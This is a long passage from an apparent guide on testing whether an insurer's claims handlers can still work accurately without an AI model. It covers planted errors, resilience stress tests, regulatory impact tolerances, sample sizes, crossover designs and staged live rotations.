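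Planted errors can be too easy to spot. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 of the fake images. They judged that 34% either looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes, but some screeners may have noticed that an image looked fake without recognizing the weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic. An insurer could avoid most of this problem by reusing real mistakes the model has made.

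Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the real ones. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone. They improved mostly at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. If the insurer plants inflated repair bills, its handlers will probably get better at spotting those but not at spotting a claim under the wrong policy. The insurer would also be measuring the catch rate of a team that expects planted errors, and that rate may fall if it stops planting them.

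The timing of planted errors matters for a similar reason. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a task without any defect came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to plant errors the morning after an outage, when everyone is alert.

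### Liu's stress test

A model can also get worse for days, for example after a bad update, and people may take a while to notice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) proposes a Resilience Stress Test that covers both single errors and longer declines. To test a longer decline, the tester chooses a result to protect, measures it while the advice is good, then makes the advice worse on purpose and keeps measuring.

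If *q*₀ is performance before the change and *q*(*t*) is performance at time *t* afterwards, the share of performance that remains is

*p*(*t*) = *q*(*t*) ÷ *q*₀.

The depth of loss, *D*, is the loss at the worst moment:

*D* = 1 − the lowest value of *p*(*t*).

The accumulated loss, *L*, is the average loss over the whole period:

*L* = the average of 1 − *p*(*t*).

In both formulas, performance above the starting level counts as zero loss. Two teams that fall to 30% of their starting level have the same *D* of 0.7. Over two equal periods, a team that recovers fully in the second period has an *L* of 0.35, and a team that stays at 30% has an *L* of 0.7.

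Liu applied these formulas to an older experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with an AI's advice. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials.

| Trials | Share of good final moves | Share of starting performance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, before the drop | .696 | 1 | 0 |
| 21–25 | .208 | .299 | .701 |
| 26–30 | .328 | .471 | .529 |

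The depth of loss was therefore 0.70 and the accumulated loss about 0.62. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from how they used the advice. They partly adapted within ten trials. But of the 48 people whose starting performance was high enough to score individually, only four (8.3%) got back to 90% of that starting level.

The starting level in this experiment includes the AI's good advice. Part of the drop comes from losing that help, so a *D* of 0.70 doesn't mean that bad advice destroyed 70% of what people could do by themselves. An insurer should also record how handlers do alone on comparable claims. It should also report plain error rates, because dividing by the starting level can make a serious failure look trivial. If right decisions fall from 98% to 95%, *D* is only about 0.03, although wrong decisions have risen from 2% to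 5% and passed the insurer's 4% limit.

For single errors, Liu compares the share of right answers before and after bad advice. The data come from two older experiments, one on judging art and one on skin conditions. Each participant made 24 judgements, five of them with misleading advice.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 non-experts | 223 people with 15.5 years' experience on average |
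| Right before bad advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after bad advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 85% |
| Relative AI reliance | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology group did much better than the art group when the advice was bad. But when the advice was good, they corrected only a tenth of their own errors. The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that experience caused the difference. Within the art group, too, people who did better after bad advice tended to do worse on the 19 judgements with good advice (correlation −0.42).

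A handler who never looked at the proposals would have a relative self-reliance of 100% and lose nothing to bad advice, but the insurer would be paying for a model the handler didn't use. Liu therefore wants any result on bad advice reported together with performance on good advice. Resisting advice can also be harmful. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some people worried about how relying on an AI would make them look. They followed its advice less often, although they knew it was right 85% of the time, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

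A manager who sees only final decisions might blame a model's bad advice for errors people made because the cases were hard. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, the share of right final answers after bad advice ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the version of the task. Nearly all of that variation was already in people's first answers. On average, the bad advice lowered the share of right answers by less than two percentage points.

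Liu also looked at whether people who judge their own performance more accurately cope better with bad advice. *Knowing About Knowing*, which supplied the data, had people estimate how many logic questions they had answered correctly and compared the estimate with the true number. Among people who initially misjudged themselves, a tutorial cut the average error from 1.67 questions to 1.14. It didn't detectably improve their answers after bad advice, with an estimated drop of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a drop of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0). A training course could therefore make the claims handlers more realistic about their abilities without making them harder to mislead.

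All of these results come from existing data that Liu examined while developing the method. The formulas are mathematically sound, but nobody yet knows how well they would predict a working team's response to a failing model. An insurer trying the test should use old claims in a copy of its system, because deliberately making the live model worse would harm customers.

### What handlers still have while the model runs

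A handler who rejects a wrong amount still has the model's summary of the file, its highlights on the invoice and the letter it drafted, none of which are available without the model. A handler could catch every planted error and still need nearly 27 minutes to do a claim by hand.

A bad result in the stress test also doesn't predict poor performance during an outage, because wrong advice can do more damage than no advice. The art group's accuracy on the five misleading cases fell from 51% before they saw the advice to 34% afterwards. If the AI had been switched off, their accuracy would presumably have stayed near 51%.

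The first decision in the two-step procedure is the closest of these measures to unaided work. But the handler knows a proposal will follow and may think less hard. Each handler also makes only two such decisions a day, with no queue building up.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to get round the problem by estimating what people would have done without the AI. Their software turns a recording of someone's screen and keystrokes into a list of steps, replaces each step that involved the AI with the steps an average person would have needed, and calculates the share of steps saved. If a job took 10 steps with the AI and would have taken 16 without it, the score is 6 ÷ 16, or about 38%.

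In a test of the score with 40 software developers, half had one hour for a task and half had four. Developers with less time would be expected to rely on the AI more, and the one-hour group averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The amount of AI-written code they kept and their own ratings of mental effort did not differ clearly between the groups. The score therefore seems to measure how much people hand over to the AI better than an acceptance rate does. But the steps without the AI are simulated, and nobody checks whether the team being scored could carry them out. For example, a claims office whose valuation software stopped working a year ago could get the same score as one whose handlers used theirs last week.

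## Planning a test without the model

To find out whether its handlers can still decide claims by hand, an insurer has to have some of them do it. Much of what can go wrong with such a test goes wrong in the planning, when someone removes the wrong thing or compares the result with the wrong figure. A sensible order for the planning is:

1. List the functions that the workflow must deliver.
2. Mark every place where the model contributes to each function.
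3. Set the limits before anyone sees a result.
4. Choose what to remove and what replaces it.
5. Choose the baselines, meaning the performance to compare the result with.
6. Work out how many cases the test needs.

Financial regulators have developed a method for the first three steps because they expect banks and insurers to plan for the loss of a supplier.

### Functions, and where the model touches them

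Since March 2022, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has required the banks and insurers it supervises to list their "important business services". Each service delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm. Mortgages as a whole are too broad to count because they include many services, and payroll doesn't count by itself because no one outside the firm uses it. By the same test, one of the claims team's functions is "customers get a correct decision", not "processing files".

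The firm then identifies the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs. The PRA calls this *mapping*. The map has to cover the whole chain of activities. If a bank can't execute a trade until its risk department clears it, the clearance belongs on the map too. A map of the invented claims office might look like this.

| Function | What the model does for it | What is left without the model |
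|---|---|---|
| Customers get a correct decision | Summarises the file, highlights mismatches, proposes an amount | The file, the manual and the handler |
| Customers with valid claims get their money | Clears each payment as unlikely to be fraud | Nothing, unless someone can release payments by hand |
| Refused customers learn why | Drafts the letter | Old letter templates |
| Urgent claims go first | Sorts the morning's queue | Order of arrival |

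People often overlook problems like the one in the second row. The handlers could decide 360 claims a day by hand, but the payment system would not pay any of them without a clearance from the model.

Some of the insurer's use of the model may be hidden in products it buys. A photo-valuation tool from another company, for example, might run on the same model and stop working the day the model is removed. These tools rarely show the model's name on screen, so the insurer may have to ask its suppliers which models they use. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to document every process that depends on an outside technology supplier. The PRA says firms should also understand which subcontractors their suppliers rely on.

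### Setting limits with impact tolerances

For each service on its list, a British bank or insurer must set an *impact tolerance*, which the PRA defines as the maximum tolerable level of disruption. To set one, the firm can assume that the service has stopped, regardless of the cause or likelihood, and judge the harm after a certain time. If the harm would be tolerable, the firm considers longer stoppages until it reaches one that would do too much damage. The tolerance must be shorter than that stoppage.

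The PRA is mainly concerned with harm to the firm's soundness, to policyholders and to financial stability. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also regulates these firms, puts more weight on customers. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) sets the tolerance at the point where any further disruption could cause "intolerable harm" to any client. The invented insurer might justify its limit of ten working days by judging that most households can cope for a week after a burst pipe, but that by the end of the second week the damp has spread and some families have no money left for a hotel.

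An impact tolerance must always include a length of time, but it can also include other measures. The PRA gives the example of a firm that won't accept less than a certain percentage of its normal capacity for a specified period. The FCA's *Operational resilience*, written before a March 2025 deadline, says most firms had set only time limits and gave little reason for choosing them. The FCA later praised firms that used harm thresholds and numerical measures other than time, according to law firm HFW's summary, *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*.

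The same reasoning applies to quality. At an error rate of 4%, 600 claims a day produce 24 wrong decisions, compared with 18 at the old team's 3%. If the insurer's complaints staff can correct at most 24 decisions a day, some customers will never get the right answer when the error rate is above 4%.

The PRA also counts a service as outside its tolerance if it continues with "insufficient integrity", and recognises that continuing a service may sometimes do more harm than suspending it.

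Tolerances must also hold at peak times, which for an insurer might mean the week after a storm. The FCA points out that firms usually have to catch up on unprocessed work after a system recovers, so the system needs to be running again well before the tolerance runs out.

The limits have to be set before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to justify a convenient figure afterwards. When the team can decide 60% of a day's claims without the model, it would pass with a limit of 50% and fail with a limit of 75%. A manager who already knew the result could make a respectable argument for either limit.

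Impact tolerances have two weaknesses as a guide for the claims office. Regulators designed them for severe disruptions to a short list of services, so an insurer may want stricter limits for ordinary work. They also apply to a single disruption, so a team that gets slightly worse at unaided work every month has no disruption to report until the model stops.

### Exit plans under DORA

Under DORA, a financial firm must have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would materially damage the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. Whether a claims model falls under this rule depends on how much the insurer relies on it, but it would be hard to argue that this insurer's model doesn't.

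The firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, weakening its legal compliance, or harming the continuity and quality of its client services. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service to another supplier or back in-house. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which details these requirements, calls for a documented exit plan for each contract, with periodic reviews and tests. Each plan must cover persistent interruptions, failed or inappropriate delivery, and an unexpected end to the contract.

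For the claims team, "back in-house" means 20 handlers working by hand. Only a test would reveal whether they would make more wrong decisions. If the rate rose from 2% to 5%, the insurer could hardly claim to have left the contract without harming quality, even if its exit plan described this arrangement and seemed complete.

The delegated regulation also requires firms to keep enough skill in-house to oversee their suppliers' contracts. An insurer could meet this requirement with two good contract managers, even if nobody on its staff could do a supplier's work, such as valuing a roof. The duty to have a workable exit plan may indirectly require someone who can, but the rules don't mention the skills of the staff who would take over.

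### What to remove, and what replaces it

What the test can reveal depends on what replaces the model. The obvious test is to switch everything off, but the insurer may be more worried about a different change, such as its vendor retiring a version or raising its prices.

| What replaces the model | What the test reveals | When that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How well the handlers do by hand | An outage that affects every supplier, or a ban on AI |
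| A fixed rule, such as paying small windscreen claims automatically | Whether a crude method is good enough for easy cases | A long outage with too few staff |
| An older model | How much the team depends on the newest version | A bad update that the insurer has to reverse |
| Another supplier's model | Whether the team can switch | The end of a contract, or a ban on one supplier |

A good result in one row is little evidence of good results in the others. A team that switches smoothly to a second supplier may still be unable to do the work by hand. The second supplier may also be less independent of the first than it seems. DORA requires firms to consider whether a supplier is hard to replace, and whether they are signing several contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. Two claims products that send their requests to the same underlying model would both stop working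 if that model failed.

The insurer can also remove one contribution at a time. It might hide the proposed amount but keep the summary and the highlights, to see how much of the benefit comes from the proposed amount. This is closest to ablation as AI researchers practise it, and a well-known problem is that two features can serve the same purpose. If the highlights and the proposed amount both alert the handler to an inflated invoice, removing either one may change almost nothing, while removing both lets the invoice through. Removing features only one at a time can therefore make a team look safer than it is.

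The FCA recommends making tests gradually more severe by removing more resources for longer. The insurer might hide the proposals first, then the highlights as well, then the whole model. The PRA wants firms to include scenarios they expect to fail, because it is useful to know at what point a service breaks. It also says a test shouldn't create a material risk of disruption, so the severe versions may have to start on old claims or on paper.

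The insurer should keep everything constant except what it removes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields, lists updates to the model during a study as a threat to the result. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the "with the model" figure will combine results from two different versions. The insurer should ask the vendor to keep the same version throughout the test or, failing that, record the date of every change.

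### Three quantities and two differences

A removal test produces at least two figures, performance with the model and current *unaided performance*. Interpreting them requires a third figure, unaided performance before people adopted the model.

In the invented team, 2% of decisions are wrong with the model and 5% without it, and 3% were wrong before adoption. When the model goes, wrong decisions therefore rise by 3 percentage points. The third figure splits this rise in two:

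(unaided now − with the model) = (unaided before − with the model) + (unaided now − unaided before)

5 − 2 = (3 − 2) + (5 − 3)

3 = 1 + 2.

The model improves on the old way of working by 1 point, and unaided work has declined by 2 points since adoption. In an outage, the insurer would therefore lose 3 points, 2 of which it had before it bought the model. A better contract with the vendor wouldn't restore those 2 points, but training or a working copy of the old software might.

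The split is only as reliable as the third figure, and old figures are often unreliable. For example, the insurer may once have counted only the errors that customers complained about. For a fair comparison, it could mix a sample of old decisions with new ones and have the same senior handlers grade them all without knowing which are which.

The old figure is also for a different team. Ten of the 30 handlers have left, and the split depends on which ten left. Suppose everyone handled the same number of claims.

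| Who left | Old error rate of those who left | Old error rate of those who stayed | What the model adds | Decline since adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mix | 3% | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| The least accurate ten | 5% | 2% | 0 points | 3 points |
| The most accurate ten | 1% | 4% | 2 points | 1 point |

The old team's average is 3% in every row. Using that average would underestimate the decline at an insurer that let its weakest handlers go, and overestimate it at one whose best handlers took voluntary redundancy. If records exist for each handler, the insurer should use the old figures of those who remain. Anyone who joined after adoption has no old figure and belongs in a separate group.

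### Calling the decline deskilling

Even with good records, several things besides the model could have caused the 2-point decline since adoption. The claims may have become harder, for example because the insurer started selling more complicated policies. The only direct way to find out is to look at people who did the same work over the same period and never had the model.

Suppose a branch office never adopted it, and wrong decisions there rose from 3% to 4% over the same years. Something other than the model must have caused that rise, and it probably affected the main office too. The part of the decline that might be due to the model is then

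(5 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 1 point.

If wrong decisions at the branch had fallen to 2% as the staff gained experience, the same subtraction would give 3 points, and the main office's own records would have shown only two-thirds of the damage. The puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues had the same pattern. Every group got faster, and only a comparison with the people who never had help showed how much faster the others might have become. The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group of this kind.

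A branch office isn't a perfect comparison, because there may be a reason it never got the model. An insurer still planning to adopt a model can get a better comparison by randomly choosing a few handlers to work without it for the first year. Keeping back four of the original 30 would have meant closing about 40 fewer claims a day, since each would have closed 22 instead of 32. But with only four people, one unusually careful handler could distort the result.

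Most insurers will read this advice after adopting the model. If every handler already has it, the insurer can ask current handlers to decide a sample of claims from before adoption, using the rules of that time, and compare the results with the original decisions. Reusing the same claims rules out harder claims as the cause of any decline. It doesn't rule out staff turnover or lapsed software, so the result is still best described as "decline since adoption".

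Suddenly losing a model can also affect people's performance, separately from any effect of having used it. Liu and colleagues allowed for this in their second experiment by taking something off the screen in both groups. A handler who returns to the old claims screen after a year may spend the first hour looking for buttons. If the insurer wants to measure skill, it should let people practise on a few claims before it starts counting, but if it wants to know what the first morning of an outage would be like, it should include that hour.

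### How many claims the test needs

Wrong decisions are rare, so a test needs many claims to measure them. To compare two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of claims needed in each condition is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two rates are really the same. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For 2% and 5%,

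*n* = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585.

The insurer therefore needs about 585 claims decided with the model and 585 without it. The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the calculation divides by the square of the difference.

| Question | Rates compared | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do errors rise when the model goes? | 2% and 5% | 585 in each condition |
| Has unaided work declined since adoption? | 3% and 5% | 1,500 in each period |
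| Did the model improve on the old way of working? | 2% and 3% | 3,800 in each condition |
| Is unaided work outside the limit? | 5% and a fixed 4% | 3,200 unaided |

The last row matters most to this insurer, and a test designed for the first row can't settle it. If the handlers decide 600 claims by hand and get 30 wrong, their observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 7%. The true rate could be within the 4% limit or well above it.

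The insurer can work out in advance how it would interpret the results from a sample of 600 claims. The team would pass with 14 errors or fewer, because the whole interval would be below 4%, and fail with 34 or more, because the whole interval would be above 4%. Anything from 15 to 33 errors, including 30, would be inconclusive, and someone should decide beforehand how to handle such a result. The PRA expects firms to gain assurance that they can stay within their tolerances, which suggests treating an inconclusive result as a reason for more testing rather than as a pass.

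The whole team would need about nine working days to collect 3,200 unaided decisions, and few insurers would do that all at once. If each handler worked without the model for two days every quarter, the team would make 720 unaided decisions a quarter and pass 3,200 after five quarters. By then, some of the staff and probably the model would have changed.

Proving deskilling would take even more graded claims. Even if the never-exposed branch had stayed at exactly 3%, the insurer would need about 2,600 from each office in each period, or more than 10,000 in all. A single claims office will rarely manage that, but it may not need to, because it can correct a decline without proving what caused it.

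Speed is far easier to measure. If a handler's daily total usually varies by about four claims either way, a drop from 32 to 18 would be obvious after a few people had worked by hand for a day.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard for new scientific claims, allowing a false alarm only 0.5% of the time. That would raise the 585 to about 990. An insurer deciding whether to retrain its own staff isn't making such a claim, so the usual 5% seems reasonable, particularly since a missed problem could do it more harm than a false alarm.

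### Grading the decisions

The formula assumes that someone knows which decisions were wrong. If one senior handler grades each decision and is wrong 3% of the time, a team with a true error rate of 2% would appear to get 4.9% wrong on claims that the insurer can only pay or refuse. The team would seem to have broken the 4% limit, but most of the disagreements would be the grader's mistakes.

A second senior handler can settle the disagreements. In the test with 585 claims in each condition, the first grader would review all 1,170 and the second about 75. At 18 claims a day, grading would take one person around 69 days. The handlers need only about 51 days in total to decide the claims, so grading would be the larger part of the cost. An insurer that budgets only for the handlers' slower work will run out of money before it has a result.

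Neither grader should see the model's proposal or know whether the handler had the model.

### Why a small team should swap conditions

With 20 handlers, the simplest design would give the model to ten chosen at random and take it away from the other ten, but the two groups may have different error rates to begin with. If handlers' error rates typically vary by 2 percentage points around the average, the two groups' average rates will differ by a point or more about a quarter of the time.

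In a *crossover*, every handler works both with and without the model. Half start with it and half without it, and then they swap. The insurer compares each handler's error rates in the two conditions, so a careless handler raises both rates and the difference stays about the same. Each of the 20 handlers would need to decide about 29 claims by hand, which takes less than two days, and another 29 with the model.

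The first period of a crossover can affect the second. For example, a handler who has spent two days working by hand may read files more closely when the model returns. Having half the team work in the opposite order helps balance out simple effects of practice or tiredness, and the insurer can exclude the first claims after each swap. Neither step provides a group that has never used the model, because everyone in a crossover has used it.

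The insurer must also choose whether to switch the model off claim by claim or for a whole day. Switching claim by claim gives a very even comparison, but handlers would carry what they saw in one proposal over to the next claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises matching the unit of randomisation to how people influence each other. Switching by whole days is probably better for one handler, and if colleagues at the same table share answers, the whole table should switch together.

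### When people avoid working without AI

Random assignment works only if people do the work they are assigned. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble with this when it tried to update its experiment on software developers (METR, 2026). In both versions, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The second version began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks.

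| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

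The missing developers and tasks were probably those that gained most from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its estimate. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the error. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

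METR ran its study again and published the data, but it couldn't trust the result. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* exaggerated when it reported that METR "couldn't repeat" the study because developers refused to take part.

The same thing could easily happen in a claims office, where it would make the team look more accurate than it is. Suppose a tenth of claims are difficult, and handlers working by hand get 20% of these wrong, compared with 3.3% of the rest. Their overall error rate is 5%. If they quietly set the difficult claims aside on days without the model, the test will show an error rate of 3.3%, and the team will pass even though its true rate is above the 4% limit.

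METR proposes several ways round the problem:

- Run shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people comply.
- Give everyone fixed tasks instead of letting them choose.
- Assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI.
- Collect records of how developers use AI in their normal work.
- Ask better survey questions, alongside studies of how people spend their time.
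- Test how well AI agents do the tasks by themselves.

The third option stops people from choosing which tasks to do by hand, but METR expects it to put off even more developers, and it needs more people to detect the same effect. The last three avoid asking anyone to work without AI, so they can't show how well people would manage. A claims office can use fixed tasks more easily than METR can, because the insurer already decides who gets which claim and pays the handlers their normal wage either way.

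The insurer should therefore assign the claims at random and count every one it assigns. It should record a claim as unfinished if the handler passes it to a colleague or leaves it until the model is back. If 60 of 600 claims are unfinished, an error rate based on the other 540 covers only the claims that the handlers were willing to do by hand.

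## Running the test on live work

Taking the model away from live work can harm the people the work is for. In the invented claims office, a customer whose claim goes to a handler without the model has a 5% chance of a wrong decision, compared with 2% for everyone else. An insurer should start with tests that can't affect customers, and move on to real claims once those tests no longer reveal problems.

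| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Staff talk through a day without the model | Steps that nobody knows how to do | Nobody |
| Replay | Handlers decide old claims by hand | Accuracy and, roughly, speed | Nobody |
| Rotation | Two handlers a day decide new claims by hand | Accuracy and speed on current claims | A few customers a day |
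| Full switch-off | The whole team loses the model | Queues, overloaded tools and confusion | Any customer with a claim that day |

### Talking it through

In a walk-through, which emergency planners call a tabletop exercise, someone reads out a scenario and the staff explain what they would do. UHN, a hospital network in Toronto, ran one for nearly 50 of its leaders, in which its records system failed on a day when the emergency departments were already busy. The insurer could use a much shorter scenario, in which the model is unavailable at nine o'clock and someone has to release that day's payments. If nobody in the room knows how, the insurer has found a serious problem just by holding a meeting.

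Aspirus Health, an American hospital group, ran five such exercises and found that many staff had never practised with paper records, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Dean Sittig, an informatics researcher, told Relias Media that at least a third of the nurses in his hospital had never worked without a computer system. The hospital had also paid for its records system partly by getting rid of fax machines and the runners who took medication orders to the pharmacy. The insurer may have paid for its model in a similar way, by cutting ten handlers' jobs.

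A walk-through can't uncover a mistaken belief that everyone in the room shares. *Ready When the Lights Go Out* (Cheung and Olson, 2025) describes an audit of the backup computers that Children's Hospital Los Angeles kept for when its records system was down. Every one had a problem. Some had stopped updating their patient lists, and some couldn't connect to a printer. In a walk-through, someone would have said "we'd use the backup computers" and the discussion would have moved on. During their own walk-throughs, the insurer's staff should sometimes stop to open the old valuation software or print a letter.

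### Replaying old claims

In a replay, handlers decide old claims by hand in a copy of the system. No decision reaches a customer, but the work doesn't shorten the queue. The invented team's 20 handlers have about ten spare hours a day between them. At nearly 27 minutes per claim, they could replay about 22 claims a day, so 600 would take 27 working days. A replay also measures accuracy better than speed, because customers don't interrupt the handlers with calls about their payments.

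An elaborate replay can seem to prove more than it does. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in a virtual copy of a South Korean hospital. Sixty staff took seven simulated outpatients from registration to payment during a simulated outage of the records system, and each patient took under 50 minutes. But the real hospital handles about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, and the exercise had more than eight staff per patient. The staff had also trained for it, and the scenario left the internal messaging system working. The exercise showed that the emergency procedure could work and exposed some faults in the software, but it couldn't show how many patients the hospital could treat that way.

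### Who can stop the test

The insurer has to decide who can stop the test, and on what signal, before any real claim goes to a handler without the model. Hospitals have had to make the same decision for simulated emergencies on working wards. Brazil, Scott and colleagues (2022) wrote the policy described in *Developing a simulation safety policy for translational simulation programs in healthcare* after near misses in their own programme. *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* lists simulated drugs, soiled equipment and misuse of staff among the risks to real patients.

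The usual remedy is a list of "no-go" conditions under which a simulation doesn't start. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation to identify and mitigate latent safety* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes 74 unannounced cardiac arrest simulations around a New York hospital. The team agreed the conditions beforehand with each area's medical and nursing directors. In the children's intensive care unit described in *Building an Adaptable Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Simulation Portfolio*, the unit's operational leaders apply the conditions. That seems right, since whoever designed a test will usually want to finish it. On a busy day, the leaders may choose a less demanding type of simulation instead of cancelling.

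Software companies have automated much of this testing. Engineers at Netflix deliberately break parts of the live service to see whether the rest keeps working, a practice known as *fault injection* or chaos engineering. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how they limit the damage. In a typical experiment, a random 1% of users get the fault and another random 1% serve as the comparison. All experiments together can affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region, and they run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are at work. If too many users can't play a video, the software ends the experiment automatically.

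Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was about five minutes old, which was too slow, so the team built a separate count that updates every second. An insurer that hears about wrong decisions through complaints would be weeks too late, so its graders have to check unaided decisions on the same day. The invented insurer might adopt these rules:

| Signal | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A handler is off sick, or a storm has brought in extra claims | Shift manager | No test that day |
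| A customer needs money urgently and the handler is stuck | The handler | A colleague finishes the claim with the model, and it counts as unfinished in the test |
| Seven or more of the day's 36 unaided decisions are wrong | Senior grader | The rotation stops until someone knows why |
| In a full switch-off, the team has closed fewer than 120 claims by midday, when it should have closed 180 | Claims manager | Everyone gets the model back |

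The limit of seven allows for chance variation in small counts. At Netflix, one device that kept failing could make a whole group look unhealthy, so the team had to raise its threshold substantially. At an error rate of 5%, about two of the insurer's 36 unaided decisions would be wrong on an average day, and seven or more would be wrong on only one day in 550. At an error rate of 20%, the rule would stop the test on about three days in five.

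The signals also have to work without whatever the test removes. *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), from AMC PSO, a group of American teaching hospitals, describes a hospital that took three days to learn that a patient had received the wrong medicine, because the records outage had also affected its system for reporting such events.

If the test stops because too many decisions are wrong, the insurer should record the stop as one of the test's results. Starting again a week later and reporting only the second attempt would hide it.

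### Protecting the customers

Without any protection, about 30 of 600 unaided decisions would be wrong, compared with 12 if the handlers had kept the model, so 18 more customers would get a wrong decision. The simplest protection is to hold every unaided decision until a grader has checked it. The customer then gets the corrected decision, perhaps a day later.

Grading 36 claims a day takes two people, and drawing them from the 20 handlers would use up the team's spare capacity. A less demanding method is to run the model without showing handlers its proposals, and hold only the decisions that differ from them. This protects fewer customers, because a handler and the model can make the same mistake. Graders would also still have to check the other claims later to measure the error rate.

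The insurer can include house fires in the test, even though mistakes on them are so costly, by checking those claims a second time before payment. Leaving house fires out would protect those customers no better, and the insurer would learn nothing about such claims.

### Two handlers a day

In a rotation, a few people work without the model each day while the others carry on as usual. A handler closes 32 claims with the model and 18 without it, so taking it from two handlers costs 28 claims and leaves a capacity of

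640 − 2 × (32 − 18) = 612 claims a day.

That is still more than the 600 that arrive. With three handlers unaided, capacity would fall to 598 and the queue would start to grow, so two is the most the team can afford. They produce 36 unaided decisions a day, and the insurer can collect

- 600 decisions in 600 ÷ 36 ≈ 17 working days;
- 3,200 decisions in 3,200 ÷ 36 ≈ 89 working days.

About 600 cases are enough to show that errors rise without the model, and about 3,200 are enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from the 4% limit. Over 20 days, each handler would take two turns. Someone should draw the order at random so that handlers can't choose an easy day.

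The margin is thin when one handler is off sick. The team can then close 608 claims with the model, but only 594 if even one person works without it, so the first rule in the table cancels the day's test. In hospitals, Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues had to interrupt 6 of the 36 simulations in *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* because of real emergencies or acutely ill patients. If the insurer also lost one day in six, the 17 days would become about 20.

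Netflix's experiments work in much the same way. They have shown that some programs waited too long for a response from a service that had slowed down, and that some services mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. But Basiri and colleagues describe two gaps that a claims office would share.

An average can hide a problem in a small group. If a fault stopped every television of an unusual brand from playing videos, the total number of videos played would hardly change. If 1% of claims are for subsidence, 600 unaided decisions will include only about six of them, so the insurer would do better to test subsidence claims by replaying old ones.

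The other gap is that a rotation tests only one kind of failure. It removes the model cleanly, but a failing model might take two minutes to answer each time, or freeze the claims screen. In Netflix's experiment, engineers made one service return errors, and the system coped. The experiment hadn't covered what went wrong in a later incident, when the service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them.

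### What a rotation misses

During a rotation, 18 colleagues still have the model. If one of the two handlers without it is unsure about an invoice, they can ask the person at the next desk, who can ask the model. Moving the two handlers to another room would make this harder, but they would also lose the ordinary advice colleagues give each other.

Getting help from senior staff is a bigger problem. Suppose each unaided handler refers two difficult claims a day to a senior colleague, who needs 27 minutes for each. Two unaided handlers would create less than two hours of work a day, but all 20 would create 18 hours, and most of the referrals would still be waiting at the end of the day.

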